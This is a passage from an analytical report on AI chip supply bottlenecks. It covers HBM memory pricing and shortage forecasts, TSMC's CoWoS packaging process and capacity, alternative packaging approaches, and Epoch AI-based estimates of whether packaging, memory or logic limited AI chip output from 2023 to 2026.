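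Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or even passed those on HBM contracts. They concluded that customers who wanted more HBM would have to pay more, probably in the negotiations for 2027. Prices seem to be moving that way. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory*, reported the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that HBM4 could reach $53 a gigabyte by 2027, which Wccftech describes as a tripling.

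At $53 a gigabyte, the 288 GB of HBM in a Rubin GPU would cost about $15,000. A rack of 72 GPUs would contain $1.1 million of HBM, or 12% of Bernstein's $9.1 million estimate of the rack's value. According to Zafar's headline, HBM4 could account for 29% of the rack's cost, but that figure probably includes the ordinary DRAM attached to the rack's CPUs, which Nvidia has tripled to 1,536 GB per CPU. AI systems therefore compete with phones and PCs for ordinary memory as well as for the wafers that could be used to make it.

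Suppliers still have reasons to make HBM when it earns less. Contracts commit them to deliver it, and a company that fell behind on one generation could lose its place in the next. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, all three suppliers acknowledge that their strategies favour HBM. Lower margins probably slow the switch to HBM but don't stop it.

### Phones and PCs

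Higher memory prices make phones, PCs and games consoles more expensive, and buyers put off replacing them. Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the shortage had cut manufacturers' margins and made price rises harder to avoid. Hively (2026) noted in November, in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, that graphics cards had also become much more expensive as DRAM supply tightened. Some buyers worsen the shortage by stockpiling. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by buyers ranging from street traders to major manufacturers.

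Weaker sales of consumer devices free some DRAM for AI. Chiam and colleagues worked out how much, and the last column of the table converts their figures into HBM at a trade ratio of three.

| Fall in consumer device shipments | DRAM freed (million gigabits) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Possible HBM, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | about 11% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | about 27% |
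| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | about 53% |

Their report describes the middle case as nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That is correct as a count of bits, but the same wafers would make only a third as many bits of HBM. The figures in the last column are also high, because they assume every freed wafer goes to HBM and suppliers have enough equipment to stack the dies.

Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15% in 2026 and thought suppliers had already planned for this. On those numbers, lower phone and PC sales can ease the HBM shortage a little but cannot end it.

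### The suppliers and their new factories

In 2025, market researchers estimated that SK Hynix had more than half of HBM sales, with Samsung and Micron at around a fifth each. Samsung's share has probably grown since then. Chiam and colleagues wrote that SK Hynix and Samsung were making better progress than Micron towards meeting Nvidia's HBM4 requirements. SemiAnalysis judged that Micron was effectively out of contention to supply HBM4 for Rubin.

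CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion. Much of the delay in adding supply comes from construction, since suppliers can't install machines until they have a cleanroom. The analyst Mike Howard writes in an abstract for the industry association SEMI that delivering machines, converting existing lines and building new factories all take years.

The next large addition to capacity is SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, which cost more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion). TrendForce, a market research company, relayed reports in 2025 that SK Hynix had opened the cleanroom early and was installing equipment. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the plant will reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and that the first phase of a larger site at Yongin will begin full-scale operation in 2027. CSIS did not expect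 SK Hynix's new plants to ease shortages until at least late 2027.

Samsung is putting $34 billion into HBM, according to *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026). Micron said at the end of 2025 that it expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. After its first wafers, a new factory still needs time to raise its output, and its HBM has to pass customers' tests.

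Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to rise by about 50% over 2026–28, and it has moved its timeline forward by more than six months. If that figure refers to wafer capacity, and demand for ordinary DRAM grew by a quarter over the same period, HBM output could rise to a little over twice its 2026 level.

The suppliers also have financial reasons to build slowly. DRAM makers have repeatedly expanded in good years and then had to sell at a loss. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023, at the bottom of the last slump. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". IDC (2026) attributes the shortage partly to deliberate restraint by the big producers, which are putting profit ahead of volume.

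### Will the shortage last until 2030?

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. On 28 October 2026 the company reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion), more than four times that of a year earlier, and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Evertiq reports that 14 large customers have signed long-term agreements, typically for five years, which cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

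Evertiq attributes the growth mainly to server DDR5, an ordinary kind of DRAM, although HBM4 shipments were rising quickly that quarter. This fits Chiam and colleagues' March account of margins.

SK Hynix benefits when people believe its forecast. Customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts at higher prices, and investors pay more for the shares, which rose 10.9% on the day of the results. The chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had similarly forecast that 2027 would be the worst year for the memory shortage on the day the company listed on Nasdaq in July (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

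SK Hynix's spending is more cautious than its forecast. According to Ganglani, the company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The 2026 figure is less than half of one quarter's operating profit. A company certain of four more years of shortage at an 80% margin would want to build as fast as it could. SK Hynix may already be doing so, since construction takes time whatever the budget. But it says it will keep the size and timing of its investment flexible, which suggests that it wants to be able to stop.

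Investors are less confident than the company. Even after the rise in October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall in AI-related shares to fears that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns will slow AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology companies cut back.

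Several analysts have warned of a glut. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for CSIS, Howell (2026) lists future overcapacity among the questions the memory boom raises. Wang (2026) writes that the memory shortage could become a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand. Castellano expects the danger to come when the new factories start production.

The wafer trade ratio would make a glut worse. If AI companies bought a quarter less HBM, suppliers could move the wafers back to ordinary DRAM, where each one yields three or four times as many bits. On the 2026 figures above, this would raise ordinary DRAM output by 7–10% without any new factories. An increase of that size can cause a large fall in prices in a market with few suppliers and slow-moving demand.

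TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity, as each customer approves particular products and can't simply switch to the cheapest. That is a fair point about HBM, but ordinary DRAM, which drove SK Hynix's record quarter, is a commodity.

The long-term agreements protect the suppliers only partly. According to Evertiq, prices under these agreements follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, so a slump would cut revenue by lowering prices to the bottom of that range. Counterpoint also sees a risk of double ordering, in which customers worried about shortages order more than they need. Some of the demand in the order books could disappear once supply improves.

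The forecast is much better supported for 2027 than for 2030. The factories that could end the shortage will mostly not be producing at full scale before late 2027, and buyers have acted on the same expectation. In August, Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that suppliers had already finished many of their negotiations over 2027 capacity. Only a sharp fall in AI spending would be likely to loosen the market before then. From 2028 there will be much more capacity. Whether it is too much depends on how quickly AI companies keep increasing their orders, and SK Hynix has no special knowledge of that.

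## How packaging joins logic and memory

An HBM stack has 1,024 or 2,048 data lines, and each must reach the logic die. With the connections for power, ground and control, each stack needs several thousand contacts, more than ordinary packaging can fit in the available space.

### Why an ordinary package is too coarse

In an ordinary package, solder bumps attach the chip directly to a substrate, a small multi-layer circuit board made of resin, glass cloth and copper. The wires on a good substrate are roughly 10 micrometres wide, with gaps of about the same width, so about 50 fit side by side in a millimetre. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, so one substrate layer could carry at most 550 wires from the stack to the logic die, about half the number an HBM3E stack needs for its data lines. The real number is lower because the holes that link the layers take up much of the space.

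Chipmaking tools can print much finer wires. Wires half a micrometre wide, with gaps of the same width, fit 1,000 to the millimetre, or 11,000 along the edge of the stack in a single layer. The contacts can also sit closer together. Bumps on an ordinary substrate are about 130 micrometres apart, while HBM's microbumps are about 55 micrometres apart, so five to six times as many fit in the same area.

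Designers could instead use fewer lines and run each faster, as they do in graphics cards. A GDDR7 memory chip has 32 data lines running at about 28 Gb/s each, which gives 112 GB/s. Matching the H100's 3.35 TB/s would take 30 of these chips, but Nvidia's largest gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 16. Sending signals that fast across a circuit board also uses more energy per bit than sending them a few millimetres across silicon.

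### CoWoS step by step

The H100, for example, has a logic die and six HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* gives the logic die's area as 814 mm².

TSMC first makes the interposer by forming copper-filled vias in a silicon wafer, as in HBM dies, and building several layers of fine wiring on top. The work resembles ordinary chipmaking, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* points out that the interposer contains wires and no transistors, so the common claim that TSMC uses its 65 nm process for it is inaccurate.

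In the next stage, chip-on-wafer, a machine sets the tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, aligning their microbumps to within a few micrometres, and heat melts the solder. Resin fills the gaps, and a moulding compound covers the wafer to hold everything in place. TSMC then turns the wafer over, grinds the back of the interposer down to about 100 micrometres to expose the copper, and adds larger bumps. A saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.

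In the final, on-substrate stage, each assembly goes onto its own substrate, and a stiffener or metal lid keeps the package flat. This stage is close to what ordinary packaging companies already do, so TSMC can outsource it to them when its own lines are full.

### Silicon interposers and silicon bridges

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit. The H100's logic die is nearly that large. The H100's interposer must hold the die and six stacks, so it is about twice as large, and TSMC prints it in several exposures whose wiring joins at the edges.

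CoWoS-S is the version of CoWoS with a full silicon interposer. It gets harder to make as the interposer grows, because large, thin pieces of silicon warp and crack, and one defect in the wiring can ruin the whole piece. TSMC has made CoWoS-S interposers up to about 3.3 times the reticle limit.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the wiring has to be dense. Most of the interposer is moulded resin with coarser copper wiring, and small silicon bridges are embedded in it under the places where two dies meet. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, bridges connect two logic dies, each close to the reticle limit, to each other and to eight HBM stacks. Because each bridge is small, a defect wastes little silicon, and TSMC can discard bad bridges before embedding the rest. Another version, CoWoS-R, has no silicon in its interposer, which makes it cheaper but limits wiring density.

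CoWoS-L combines silicon, resin and copper, which expand by different amounts when they heat up, so the package bends. Nvidia's Blackwell had low yields in 2024 until the company changed the chip's design. Nvidia blamed a flaw in its own design, and press reports linked the low yields to this mismatch in expansion. In January 2025 Nvidia said it was moving mostly to CoWoS-L and that CoWoS-S capacity would be converted to match. Capacity for one version therefore cannot immediately be used for the other.

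### More wafers, fewer chips per wafer

Analysts measure packaging capacity in interposer wafers per month. The larger the interposer, the fewer fit on each wafer. The table is based on square interposers laid out in rows on a 300 mm wafer with a 3 mm unusable rim.

| Interposer area (multiples of the reticle limit) | Side (mm) | Packages per wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (roughly an H100) | 41 | 31 | 75% |
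| 3.3 (roughly a Blackwell) | 53 | 17 | 68% |
| 5 | 66 | 12 | 73% |
| 9 | 88 | 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 110 | 3 | 51% |

Real interposers are not exactly square, and analysts usually assume about 29 H100s or 16 Blackwells per wafer. The larger sizes in the table come from TSMC's plans. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing versions nine and 14 times the limit, according to the transcript 张 published.

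A packaging line that processes 40,000 wafers a month, all carrying H100-sized interposers, can make 1.24 million packages a month. If it doubles to 80,000 wafers and switches to Blackwell-sized interposers, it makes 1.36 million, only 10% more. With interposers of five times the reticle limit, the doubled line would make 960,000, fewer than before it doubled.

The larger packages also hold more silicon. In the Blackwell case, the doubled line joins 2.7 million logic dies a month, 2.2 times as many as before, and 46% more HBM stacks. Wafers per month is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips but a better guide to computing power, since the number of logic dies roughly doubled along with the wafers.

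### What a failed package costs

Once the resin has set, nobody can take a failed package apart and reuse its good dies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the big designers spent $4 on CoWoS for every $18 of other components in their chips, so a failure at the end of the line wastes all $22.

| Packaging yield | Value scrapped per good package | As a share of the packaging price |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | $0.45 | 11% |
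| 95% | $1.16 | 29% |
| 90% | $2.44 | 61% |

The table assumes that every fault is found only at the end. Some appear earlier and waste less, but the rising price of HBM makes each failure more expensive. At the price Bernstein expects for 2027, a failed Rubin package would waste about $15,000 of memory alone. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent roughly $53 billion on components in 2025, so one percentage point of packaging yield was worth about half a billion dollars that year.

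These proportions give TSMC a large advantage over newer packaging suppliers. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a yield above 98% in May. A rival with a 90% yield would have to charge about 45% less than TSMC for packaging to match the cost of the finished chip, while also paying for new equipment.

They also mean that TSMC could raise its packaging prices without deterring many buyers. TrendForce reported in October that TSMC was considering a rise of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed this. If packaging's share of component costs were the same as in 2024, a 20% rise would add less than 4% to the cost of a chip's components.

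### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. When an analyst asked in October 2025 for the 2026 plan, management said only that capacity was very tight, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift. Brokerages such as Mizuho and Morgan Stanley and research firms such as TrendForce and SemiAnalysis estimate capacity from equipment orders, suppliers' comments and customers' plans.

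| End of year | Estimated TSMC CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more |
| 2028 | about 260,000 |

Estimates for 2026 vary widely, even though the year is almost over. This is probably partly because some are older, since forecasters raised their numbers as the year went on. Mizuho raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 in July, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. Definitions may account for some of the remaining difference, because a count can include or exclude work that TSMC outsources.

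The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is 50,000 wafers a month. At 17 packages per wafer, that is about 10 million Blackwell-sized chips a year.

The later figures are even less well supported. Chen (2026) attributed the figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* to market talk. *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？*, a summary of analysts' outlook by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, gives 220,000 for the end of 2027. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a TechNews report and gives 130,000 for the end of 2026.

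The Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES, in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), expects the world to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22 million. At 12 to 17 packages per wafer, these would need an average of 110,000 to 155,000 wafers a month. If capacity grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month over the year, it would average about 165,000, leaving some for server processors and networking chips. The shipment forecast is therefore roughly consistent with the capacity estimates, though they may share sources. The calculation is also sensitive to the number of packages per wafer, which, Epoch AI notes, neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose.

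### Why packaging could expand so quickly

On these estimates, CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Neither memory nor leading-edge logic grew at a similar rate. Counterpoint forecasts DRAM growth of about 50% over three years.

Packaging uses older and cheaper tools than logic manufacturing does. Printing lines half a micrometre wide takes a type of lithography machine that chipmakers already had in the 1990s, whereas an N3 logic fab needs extreme ultraviolet machines, which only one company makes. Much of the other packaging equipment is for placing, bonding, moulding and grinding. TSMC can also put a packaging line in a building designed for other uses. In 2024 it bought a display factory in southern Taiwan from the panel maker Innolux for about $530 million and converted it.

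Waiting times are also shorter for packaging than for logic. In July, Chen said CoWoS equipment took at least seven to nine months to deliver, and Tom's Hardware reported eight months in October. A new logic fab takes three to five years to reach full output.

TSMC also doesn't have to do all the work itself. The world's largest outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) are ASE of Taiwan, which owns another big packager, SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. They can take on the on-substrate stage or run their own processes similar to CoWoS. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) described them expanding in July. In November, Nvidia said it was working with Amkor and SPIL to add packaging capacity for its current and next chips.

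So far the overflow has been mostly less demanding products. According to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), TSMC's lines were full in November and it was serving makers of AI accelerators first. Orders for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips, were moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL's combined capacity for this work to pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027.

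### What still holds it back

Despite this growth, Wei told analysts in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "still in shortage mode". Larger packages and other products have absorbed part of the new capacity. AI agents need CPUs to run their tools and software, and Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects this demand to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. Mizuho cited server CPUs as a reason for raising its forecast.

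Equipment has become harder to get. In July, TSMC's finance chief said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Chen reported that month that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders, and that the delay had raised fears of late deliveries. By October, according to 张's transcript, the finance chief acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but said TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance.

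Testing is another limit. On the July call, Wei told an analyst that some customers' products now needed more testers, which were in short supply, so TSMC had to spend more on them. A package with more dies has more connections to check, and each failure costs more, so designers have good reason to test for longer.

Substrate production may expand more slowly than CoWoS capacity. Substrates have to be larger than the interposers they carry, so they grow with the package, and they usually need more layers as well. Both changes make defects more likely. Advanced substrates also depend on a few specialised materials, including an insulating film that comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

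Nvidia evidently expects other companies to run short of substrates, since a chip designer would otherwise have little reason to reserve capacity so far ahead. Its November announcement included an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all of the extra capacity by the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement. By comparison, TSMC waits about eight months for a packaging tool. Nvidia also signed an agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

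TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but still has to send some of them to Taiwan for packaging. In July it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, including packaging plants, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule.

### Intel's EMIB

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) also uses small silicon bridges, but places them in the substrate. This removes the need for an interposer, avoiding both shortages of interposer wafers and the area wasted at their edges. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges so that power can reach the memory more directly, which helps with HBM4.

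Intel has sold products that use EMIB since 2017, including large numbers of its Xeon server processors, but it has much less experience packaging other companies' AI chips. AsiaAI.FYI reported in September that Intel was positioning EMIB-T for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon, which suggests that most of this business was still to come.

The DIGITIMES forecast implies a ceiling on EMIB's contribution in 2027. If TSMC packages 85.8% of the 26 million accelerators, other companies package about 3.7 million. Intel would share those with ASE, Amkor and, depending on what DIGITIMES counts, packagers in China. Even if Intel packaged half of them, it would supply about 7% of the market, though that would still help a designer who could not get enough CoWoS.

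EMIB also does not relieve the substrate shortage. Its substrates are harder to manufacture because they need precise cavities for the bridges, so a large shift to EMIB would move some of the pressure from TSMC's lines to substrate makers such as Kinsus.

### Packaging on panels

The other alternative replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC calls its version CoPoS, for chip-on-panel-on-substrate. Square packages fill a square panel better than they fill a round wafer, at least when the panel's dimensions are close to a multiple of the package's. According to press reports, the panel is 310 mm on each side, which gives it 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer.

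| Interposer area (multiples of the reticle limit) | Per 300 mm wafer | Per 310 mm panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 16 | 33% |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| 14 | 3 | 4 | 33% |

At five times the reticle limit, the gain is slightly less than the extra area, so the panel uses space no better. At nine times, it uses space much better. At 14 times, a square package leaves a wide strip of the panel empty, although a designer could choose a different shape.

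Panels also bring manufacturing problems. Most packaging machines handle round wafers, so a panel line needs new machines, and a large flat panel made of several materials warps more easily than a silicon wafer.

TSMC is not yet making products on panels. Wei said in July 2026 that most of its advanced packaging was still CoWoS and that it was developing a cheaper alternative, whose production line would need about another year to mature. He presented CoPoS in October as a way to control costs. Production could therefore begin in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and a new process usually takes a year or more to reach large volumes. If forecasts for CoWoS are right, TSMC will be processing more than 200,000 round wafers a month by then, so panels are unlikely to make much difference to the supply of AI chips before 2029.

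## Which input limited AI chip output from 2023 to 2026

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the newest AI chips came to need much more memory each. Together these changes moved the bottleneck from packaging to HBM. In 2026 most designers moved their leading chips to TSMC's N3 process, and logic wafers became scarce too.

The evidence for 2023 comes mostly from suppliers' statements. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told reporters that the company was short of CoWoS capacity and could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, but that the shortage should ease within about a year and a half. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI has estimated how much of each input went into AI chips each quarter.

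### How Epoch AI counts the inputs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The calculation starts with the number of each type of chip sold in a quarter and works back to when factories used the inputs, usually eight to ten weeks before the sale.

Epoch AI separately adds chips that have used up inputs but don't appear in sales. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of unfinished products and another $8.8 billion of finished ones in its accounts for January 2026. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the portion that is probably GPUs by the cost of the parts in one GPU. A chip typically waits one to four weeks as a bare logic die and then spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and testing, so Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips had already used memory and packaging.

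Epoch AI also counts chips that went unsold because of export rules. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in 2025, which is 600,000 to 700,000 chips by the same method. Independent reports gave the same number, which supports the cost estimates.

Three formulas then turn chips into inputs:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × logic die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

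HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package scraps the logic dies and memory inside it.

The last step is to divide each total by the world's supply, which Epoch AI estimates differently for each input. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from a process by the price of a wafer, then by TSMC's share of world capacity. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.81 billion from its N5 family, which is about 617,000 wafers at $17,500 each. TSMC had 90% of world capacity, so the world's supply was about 686,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

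HBM is the hardest input to estimate, because suppliers sell several generations at different prices and disclose little about any of them. Epoch AI measures it in dollars. It takes Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and allocates them to quarters using disclosures from SK Hynix and Micron. For instance, SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing a company's HBM revenue by its estimated market share gives the size of the market in a quarter.

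Outside estimates mostly agree with the results. SemiAnalysis's counts of N3 wafers for 2025 are 4–13% lower, depending on the quarter. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The two differ more on Google, for which JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000, though JP Morgan's number may include chips that Google's partner Broadcom makes for other customers.

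### How many B300s the 2025 supply could have made

The B300 is the version of Nvidia's Blackwell with 288 GB of HBM, and it accounted for 63% of unit sales by the end of 2025. The formulas can be run backwards to find how many B300s the year's entire supply of each input would have allowed. The calculation needs these numbers, several of which are assumptions:

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
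| Logic dies per chip | 2 | Nvidia's design |
| Logic dies per wafer, before losses | 60 | a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's, and a 3 mm unusable rim |
| Logic die yield | 70% | within Epoch AI's range of 50–85% |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 16 | analysts' usual figure for Blackwell |
| Packaging yield | 95% | the bottom of Epoch AI's range for mature CoWoS |
| HBM per chip | 288 GB | Nvidia's specification |
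| HBM price | $15 per GB | worked out below |
| TSMC's N5-family wafers in 2025 | 2.17 million | TSMC's revenue at $17,500 a wafer |
| CoWoS wafers in 2025 | 644,000 | Epoch AI's 377,000 for Nvidia, which was 58.5% of supply |
| HBM sold in 2025 | $35 billion | Micron's figure |

The HBM price comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the parts of an H200, an H100 with more memory, cost $3,480. About $420 of that is logic and $410 packaging. Allowing another $500 for small components leaves roughly $2,150 for 141 GB of HBM, or $15 per GB.

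A wafer with 60 dies has enough for 30 B300s, so the logic supply would have allowed 2.17 million × 30 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 43 million chips. Packaging would have allowed 644,000 × 16 × 0.95, or 9.8 million. The memory for one B300 costs $4,320, so HBM would have allowed $35 billion × 0.95 ÷ $4,320, or 7.7 million. The table also covers the older H100, which has one logic die and 80 GB of HBM and fits 29 to a CoWoS wafer.

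| Input | Most B300s possible (millions) | Most H100s possible (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| N5-family logic | 43 | 87 |
| CoWoS packaging | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| HBM | 7.7 | 27.7 |

Both columns assume the same supply, but memory limits output if every chip is a B300, and packaging limits it if every chip is an H100. On these figures, suppliers sold about 3,600 GB of HBM in 2025 for every CoWoS wafer that TSMC could process. A wafer of H100s uses only 2,320 GB, while a wafer of B300s uses 4,608 GB, more than was available. Nvidia's change of product was therefore enough to move the shortage from packaging to memory, even if suppliers had expanded both at the same rate.

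The limits from memory and packaging are close enough that the assumptions could change which is lower. If HBM cost less than about $11.80 per GB, the same $35 billion would have bought enough that packaging would have been the limit for B300s too. The tall HBM3E stacks in a B300 more likely cost above $15 per GB than below it, which would strengthen the result that memory was the limit for B300s. Packaging yield affects all three rows equally, so it can't change their order. No plausible assumption would make logic the lowest. Even at a 50% logic yield, there would have been enough for 31 million chips.

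The logic figure also assumes that AI chips could have used every N5 wafer, including those that became phone and server processors. But about 18% of the wafers would have been enough to make the 7.7 million chips that the memory supply allowed.

### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI's estimates of what the four designers actually used follow the same order:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM sales | World HBM sales |
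|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% | $7.5 billion |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% | $6.5 billion |
| July–September 2025 | 86% | 92% | $9.5 billion |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% | $11.2 billion |

Their share of HBM was between 64% and 68% throughout 2024. Their share of 3 to 5 nm logic was 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

If TSMC's packaging capacity grew steadily through 2025, it could package about a fifth more wafers in the second quarter than in the first. The four designers' share of that capacity fell from 99% to 83%, so they would have used about the same number of wafers in both quarters. If packaging alone had been limiting them, they would have filled the new capacity.

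Part of that fall has other explanations. The H20s that Nvidia could not sell had used roughly 23,000 CoWoS wafers, mostly around the turn of the year, and that demand disappeared. Drawing a straight line between year-end estimates may also put too much of the growth in spring. Even so, the share stayed near 85% for the rest of the year, while the designers' share of HBM kept rising.

Spending moved in the same direction. The table gives the four designers' spending on chip components, in billions of dollars:

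| Component | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 55% | 31.5 | 60% |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 18% | 8.3 | 16% |
| Logic | 3.1 | 14% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 13% | 5.3 | 10% |
| Total | 22.0 | | 52.1 | |

Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about half of component costs in the first quarter of 2024 and about two thirds in the last quarter of 2025. The designers spent $3.00 on HBM for every dollar of CoWoS in 2024 and $3.80 in 2025, which fits the move to chips with more memory. A cost share alone is weak evidence of scarcity, but it determines how much a price rise adds to the total cost. If HBM prices had doubled in 2025, the average chip's component costs would have risen by 60%, compared with 13% if logic wafer prices had doubled.

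### Why Epoch AI's figures differ

Epoch AI has published several versions of these shares. Its methodology gives the four designers 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic in 2025. Its separate estimate for that year, quoted earlier, is over 90% for CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for logic. The post introducing the explorer gives 11% for logic in both 2024 and 2025.

Most of the gap comes from counting different months of supply. The estimate with the higher shares assumes that factories finish logic wafers 16 weeks before a chip ships, instead of 10. It therefore compares chips made in 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Fabs made 3.2–3.5 million wafers in that period, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025, and this difference alone would raise a 10% share to just over 11%. The estimate similarly compares CoWoS use with 580,000–625,000 wafers instead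 of about 644,000, which would raise an 87% share to roughly 93%.

One version also assumes that half of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging, while the other assumes 70%. These choices move the results by a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between logic and the other two inputs. They matter more for comparing packaging with memory, because those shares are close for 2025 as a whole. The quarterly figures are a better guide to which of the two shares was larger, although Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual HBM totals than in any single quarter.

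### What a share can show

Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even if the memory makers had idle factories. Their high share of HBM purchases therefore does not prove a shortage.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply by the value of HBM sold, which makes this problem worse for HBM. If SK Hynix had left half its HBM lines empty in late 2025, the four designers could still have bought 97% of what it and its competitors sold. For CoWoS, Epoch AI measures supply by the capacity of TSMC's lines, so a share of 98% does indicate that the lines were nearly full. That capacity is itself an estimate, though, and in many of Epoch AI's simulations the designers used more packaging in early 2025 than TSMC could supply.

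The designers' share of HBM can also rise because other buyers leave. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, it jumped from 64% to 85%. The four designers' spending rose by only about $0.7 billion, while other buyers' spending fell by $1.7 billion, largely because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before new US export rules. Most of that jump therefore reflects who was allowed to buy. The later rise to 97%, over three quarters, is better evidence of growing demand, because HBM sales grew by more than 70% in that time and the designers took nearly all the increase.

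The 10% share means only that designers could outbid phone and PC makers for more wafers, not that there was spare supply. Epoch AI notes that other customers kept advanced logic fabs heavily used in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, TSMC described its AI capacity as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

If AI chips use 10% of the wafers, their output could in principle grow tenfold before using up the existing supply. At 60% it could grow by two thirds, and at 86% by only 16%.

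### Prices, stock and prepayments

The best other evidence of whether packaging was really short is what TSMC said and what chip designers did. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026. By mid-2025, industry reports described stocks building up for CoWoS-S, the older version, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs was still tight. This supports the estimate that the general packaging shortage had eased by then, except for the newest chips. Prices are not much help because TSMC did not raise them to whatever buyers would pay.

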